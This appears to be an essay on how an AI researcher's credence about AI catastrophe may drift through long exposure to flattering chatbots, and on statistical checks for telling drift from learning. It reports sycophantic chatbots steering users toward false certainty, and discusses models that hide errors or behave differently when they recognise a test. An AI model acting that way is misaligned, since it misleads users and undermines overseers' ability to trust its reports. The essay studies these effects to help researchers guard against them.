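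When the chatbot chose the fact at random, the user very rarely became 99 per cent sure of something false. This happened more often even when the chatbot chose the most flattering reply only one time in ten. When it always flattered her and could invent facts, it happened in half of the conversations. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but did not prevent it. Making the user aware that the chatbot might be flattering her did not prevent it either.

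True facts can mislead her because a fact's value as evidence depends on how the chatbot chose it. In this set-up, a supporting fact chosen at random multiplies the odds that she is right by 1.5. Suppose instead that the chatbot has two facts to choose from and shows her a supporting one whenever it can. She will see one 84 per cent of the time if she is right and 64 per cent if she is wrong, so it should multiply the odds by only 1.3. With ten facts to choose from, the chatbot could find a supporting one more than 99 per cent of the time whether she is right or wrong, so it would be almost no evidence. Twelve facts chosen this way would raise her confidence from 50 to 99 per cent if she assumed each was chosen at random, but the correct figure would be about 52.

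Even if all twelve facts pass the four checks, the user's shift is still drift, because the evidence she saw does not support it once she allows for how the facts were selected. The simulation shows that careful reasoning about each fact is not enough to prevent drift, though it doesn't show how often real people drift this way.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar idea by asking 557 people to find the rule behind sets of three numbers. The first set was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. After each guess, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave the person another example.

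| How the chatbot gave examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a fixed list, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately flattering one. More people dropped out of the fixed-list group than the other groups, which may have made its result look better. The task took about five minutes and had nothing to do with risk. Still, the people who learned most saw examples that did not depend on what they already thought.

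A researcher can check for selective reading by choosing some papers through a procedure that ignores their current view, such as reading every tenth safety paper in a conference programme. If those papers support the new view much less than the papers in the log do, the researcher, or a model, has probably been selecting papers that favour it.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is a benchmark that distinguishes drift from evidence-driven revision, a distinction much like the one between drift and learning. It contains 2,400 series of conversations in which a user's views on subjects such as health and politics may change. In some sessions the user meets new evidence, and in others a model has the chance to nudge the user without any. Annotators rated the user's views after each session and had a log of any new facts to refer to.

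The annotators agreed well about what the user believed, but they did not have to work out why. A schedule set in advance determined where new evidence would appear, and a language model generated 60 per cent of the series. A real researcher has no such schedule but can keep a similar evidence log by ending each session with a note of any new fact and its source. If the credence fell by 12 points and the log is almost empty, learning is a less likely explanation. If the log is long, the researcher still has to judge how much weight the facts deserve.

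### A test of how the credence moved

Another approach ignores the reasons and uses only the credences. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) start from the fact that a person who follows Bayes' rule has an expected later credence equal to their present one. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is highest at 50 per cent and zero when the person is sure either way. For a Bayesian, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty.

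To see why, suppose a credence moves once, from p to q. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Before the evidence arrives, the person knows p, so 2p − 1 is fixed. A Bayesian's q equals p on average, so p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression. The same applies to every later change, so the sums also match on average.

In the coding session with the impossible test, for instance, a credence of 0.20 had a 64 per cent chance of rising to 0.25 and a 36 per cent chance of falling to about 0.11. The expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.0044.

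In one log, the researcher's estimate might swing between 0.20 and 0.35, while in another it falls from 0.20 to 0.02 in six equal steps.

| | Swinging log | Sliding log |
|---|---|---|
| Credences | 0.20, 0.35, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.17, 0.14, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Movement | 4 × 0.15² = 0.09 | 6 × 0.03² = 0.0054 |
| Fall in uncertainty | 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 | 0.16 − 0.0196 = 0.1404 |
| Movement minus fall | +0.09 | −0.135 |

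The swinging researcher changed their mind four times and ended no more certain than before, while the sliding researcher became nearly sure with very little movement. Either pattern, repeated across many questions, would probably indicate a mistake, though a different one for each researcher.

People tend to show too much movement if they give new evidence too much weight or forget what they knew before. They tend to show too little if they give new evidence too little weight or read it as support for what they already think. Drift can produce either result, so neither result can identify it. A researcher who changes their mind after each long conversation, then changes it back after talking to colleagues, will show too much movement. A researcher who becomes slightly more reassured every week will show too little, as a stubborn person would.

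A single slide may also be rational. Suppose the claim is that, before the end of the year, a model will cause an incident its developer can't contain. The researcher starts at 20 per cent and thinks the incident is equally likely to happen in any remaining month. Each quiet month should then lower the credence by 1.5 to 2 points. After eleven quiet months it should be about 1.8 per cent, almost the same slide as in the table. In the one year in five when the incident happens, the credence jumps by at least 80 points, and these jumps make the averages match. Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example about a politician who may commit a gaffe, and show that the test cannot reject one slow slide, however small its movement.

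The researcher therefore needs many questions. In a 2019 working version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement is at least 3. The sliding log contributes 0.0054 to that total and the swinging log 0.09. A question that starts at 20 per cent and resolves should contribute 0.16 on average, so a researcher would need about 19 such questions to reach 3.

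Even then the test would often miss mild errors. In simulations, people who gave evidence 20 per cent too much weight failed the test 23 per cent of the time with 30 questions and 62 per cent with 100. A researcher could record 100 forecasts about next year's AI models, but few people have 100 separate views about AI catastrophe.

Ordinary variation in a person's answers also adds movement. If the answers vary by about 5 points around a steady credence near 25 per cent, each new entry adds about 0.005. Noise would then account for about 0.02 of the 0.09 total from the four changes in the swinging log.

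The working paper applies the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their credences moved 20 per cent more than they should have for the certainty they gained. The excess was also a fairly stable trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, those whose credences moved too much in the first half of a year usually showed the same excess in the second half.

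This suggests that the test can be useful even if the researcher isn't a perfect Bayesian. They could log 50 forecasts about AI and 50 about sport, elections and the economy over the same months. If their forecasts moved 20 per cent too much in both sets, they probably forecast that way in general. If only the AI forecasts moved too much, the difference would need explaining, although the researcher might simply know more about AI or care more about it.

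Augenblick and Rabin expect other tests to be better at detecting a steady push in one direction. The simplest is to write every question so that a higher number means a more reassuring answer, then check whether the average change is close to zero. If the answers to 30 separate questions all rose over the spring, chance would be an unlikely cause. But a single encouraging discovery could raise all 30, so the researcher would again have to ask whether the reasons were good.

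Opposite errors can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Months of conversation provide many pieces of weak evidence, while a paper or an incident can be strong evidence. The researcher in the invented log may have made both mistakes, by giving candid replies too much weight and the March release too little. The excess reassurance from the replies would be drift, but underreacting to the release would be drift only if the conversations had caused it.

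Finally, the test checks only whether the credences are consistent with each other. A person can pass it while misjudging their source of evidence, as long as they update correctly for the source they think they have. For example, a researcher might treat the answers of a model trained to please as impartial. Adding the final outcome to the log exposes many such errors, but nobody can yet add the outcome of a claim about 2100.

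### The same number for a different question

A credence can also change because the researcher now interprets the claim differently. Suppose that 10 of the 30 points in January came from futures in which officials keep their titles but AI systems overrule them on most decisions. By July the researcher no longer counts this as the end of human control. The credence falls to 20, although the researcher expects the same futures as before.

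In 1976 the management researchers Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager described three kinds of change in people's answers before and after a training programme. Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, define them as follows:

| Kind of change | What it means | Example from AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | The thing itself has changed, and the person's scale and concept have not | The researcher trusts models more because newer ones hide fewer errors |
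| Beta | The person's scale has changed | Behaviour that earned 5 out of 10 for honesty now earns 7 |
| Gamma | The person's concept has changed | "Aligned" used to mean safe even when nobody is watching, and now means well behaved in ordinary use |

Probabilities should be less prone to beta change than ratings of trust or honesty, because 30 per cent has a fixed meaning and a point on a rating scale does not. Gamma change can affect both, even if the researcher copies the claim word for word into every entry.

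To look for gamma change, the researcher can write a full definition in January and answer the question twice in July, first without rereading the definition and then using it. Suppose the claim is that today's methods will produce an aligned superhuman system. In January the researcher gives it 20 per cent and defines "aligned" as "does not act against its operators' intentions, even when it could do so undetected". In July they give it 50 per cent, then reread the definition and give it 22 per cent. Under the January definition, their estimate has risen by 2 points rather than 30.

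The other 28 points aren't necessarily a mistake, because the researcher may have good reasons to prefer the new definition. But they should then defend the new definition as better, and not tell colleagues that their estimate of the old danger has fallen by that much.

Concrete scenarios can reveal a change in either the scale or the concept. Bedeian and colleagues propose asking people to rate both their actual workplace and their ideal one, before and after a programme. The programme could improve the actual workplace but, by definition, not the ideal one, so any change in a person's ratings of the ideal must come from a change in their scale or their concept.

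A researcher can use fixed written scenarios in the same way. For example, in January they might write ten short descriptions of a model's behaviour and rate the model's honesty in each from 1 to 10. One might read: "The model finds that it gave a wrong figure yesterday. It uses the correct figure today and does not mention the change." In July they would rate the same ten scenarios without looking at the old ratings, then compare the two sets.

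Suppose the researcher rates every scenario 2 points higher in July than in January, and their rating of the model they actually use has also risen, from 5 to 7. January's 5 is then equivalent to July's 7, so the researcher has become more lenient and sees no real improvement in the model. If the increase differs between low and high ratings, a straight line fitted through the ten pairs of ratings gives the conversion. If the two sets of ratings are barely related, Bedeian and colleagues would suspect that the concept itself has changed, and no conversion would make the old ratings comparable.

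A researcher can also become more lenient for a good reason, such as learning that a behaviour they found alarming has an innocent technical cause. They should therefore look at which scenarios' ratings changed. An explanation of why models drop old figures would justify a higher rating for the scenario about the wrong figure, but not for the other nine.

Psychologists call this kind of problem response shift. Howard (1980) argues in *Response-Shift Bias* that an intervention can invalidate even a properly randomised experiment if it changes the standard people use to rate themselves. Only the treated group acquires the new standard, so randomisation does not remove the error. Randomly assigning staggered start times would have the same weakness if exposure changed how the early starters understood the questions.

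The change can also hide learning. *Back to the future* (2020) describes how people may finish a programme with lower scores than they started with, even though they understand more, because they now know what the questions involve. A researcher might rate their understanding of language models at 7 out of 10 in January and 5 in July, after 200 hours of work showed them how much they had missed.

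Howard recommends asking people, after the intervention, to rate how they were before it, so that they judge both times by the same standard. This researcher might say in July that their January understanding was really a 3, and a rise from 3 to 5 is probably closer to the truth than the logged fall from 7 to 5. But people tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were, so the retrospective rating may misstate what the researcher thought in January. The log preserves the January answer, though not the standard behind it. The researcher can keep both ratings and look more closely wherever they disagree.

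### When exposure changes the standards themselves

Every check described so far depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a good reason. If exposure has distorted the researcher's standards, their own review of the log will be distorted too.

A small change in how the researcher weighs evidence can greatly change their credence. Suppose that in January they think a candid reply is equally likely from a safe model and an unsafe one, so such replies don't affect their credence in catastrophe. By July they think a candid reply is 1.1 times as likely from a safe model. If they count 20 such replies as independent evidence, the odds of catastrophe fall by a factor of 6.7, and a credence of 30 per cent falls to 6 per cent. The arithmetic is correct in both months. When the researcher rereads the January entry, they may think that not counting candid replies was a beginner's mistake.

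Short experiments suggest that flattery can affect how people judge a source. Batista and Griffiths describe work by Rathje and colleagues, in which people rated flattering replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that gave them again, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted flattering models more and considered them less biased. Neither result shows a lasting change in how people weigh evidence about AI risk. But a researcher's sense that a model has become a fairer guide than it once seemed could result from the influence they are trying to detect.

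Suspecting the influence may not be enough either. Chandra and colleagues mention two chatbot users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who developed delusional beliefs and continued to spiral even after they suspected that their chatbots were flattering them. These cases are extreme and far from ordinary research work, but in the simulation even a perfect reasoner who knew how the chatbot chose its replies remained vulnerable.

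Learning changes standards too, so a researcher who treated every change of standard as drift would have to reject all expertise. A medical student who has studied thousands of X-rays notices shadows that meant nothing to her in her first year, and she would be wrong to return to her old way of reading them. Dalrymple could make the same argument about his hours with models.

The student, however, can show that her new standard is better. She can use biopsies and later scans to check whether the shadows she noticed were tumours, and she can compare her readings with those of people without her training. A researcher who has spent months with models needs similar checks, and can get some of them from outside judges and from forecasts that resolve soon.

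Outside judges can apply a standard that the researcher's conversations have not altered. They could read the entries blind and say how much weight they would give to a candid reply. If they all put the ratio near 1 and the researcher puts it at 1.1, the comparison shows exactly where they disagree. It can't settle who is right, because the judges may lack the experience that changed the researcher's mind, much as a first-year student would be a poor judge of the trained one. The judges may also have picked up the new standard themselves, from colleagues or from models they use.

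A forecast can test the disagreement directly if the two standards give different predictions. Suppose the researcher now believes that models that are candid in conversation are also less likely to hide errors in their work. Under the January standard, such a model should hide 30 per cent of the errors it finds, like any other model, and under the July standard it should hide 15 per cent. A colleague runs 40 tests, in each of which the model comes across an error that the user would probably miss.

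| Errors hidden in 40 tests | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 6 | July's standard, by about 12 to 1 |
| 12 | January's standard, by about 18 to 1 |

Either result would be strong evidence that doesn't depend on how the researcher feels about the model. The researcher shouldn't choose the forecasts alone, because if their standard has changed, they could pick tests that the model will easily pass. A colleague who still holds the January standard should help write the forecasts, and both should agree before the first test on what each result would mean.

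Even a clear result would apply mainly to models of about the same capability, in situations like those of the test. A model might report errors because it has recognised the test, and could behave differently elsewhere. In the existential risk tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. A researcher could similarly be right about how often today's models hide errors and still be wrong about what a far more capable system would do. If the old and new standards lead to the same predictions for every existing model, no forecast can distinguish between them until more capable models arrive.
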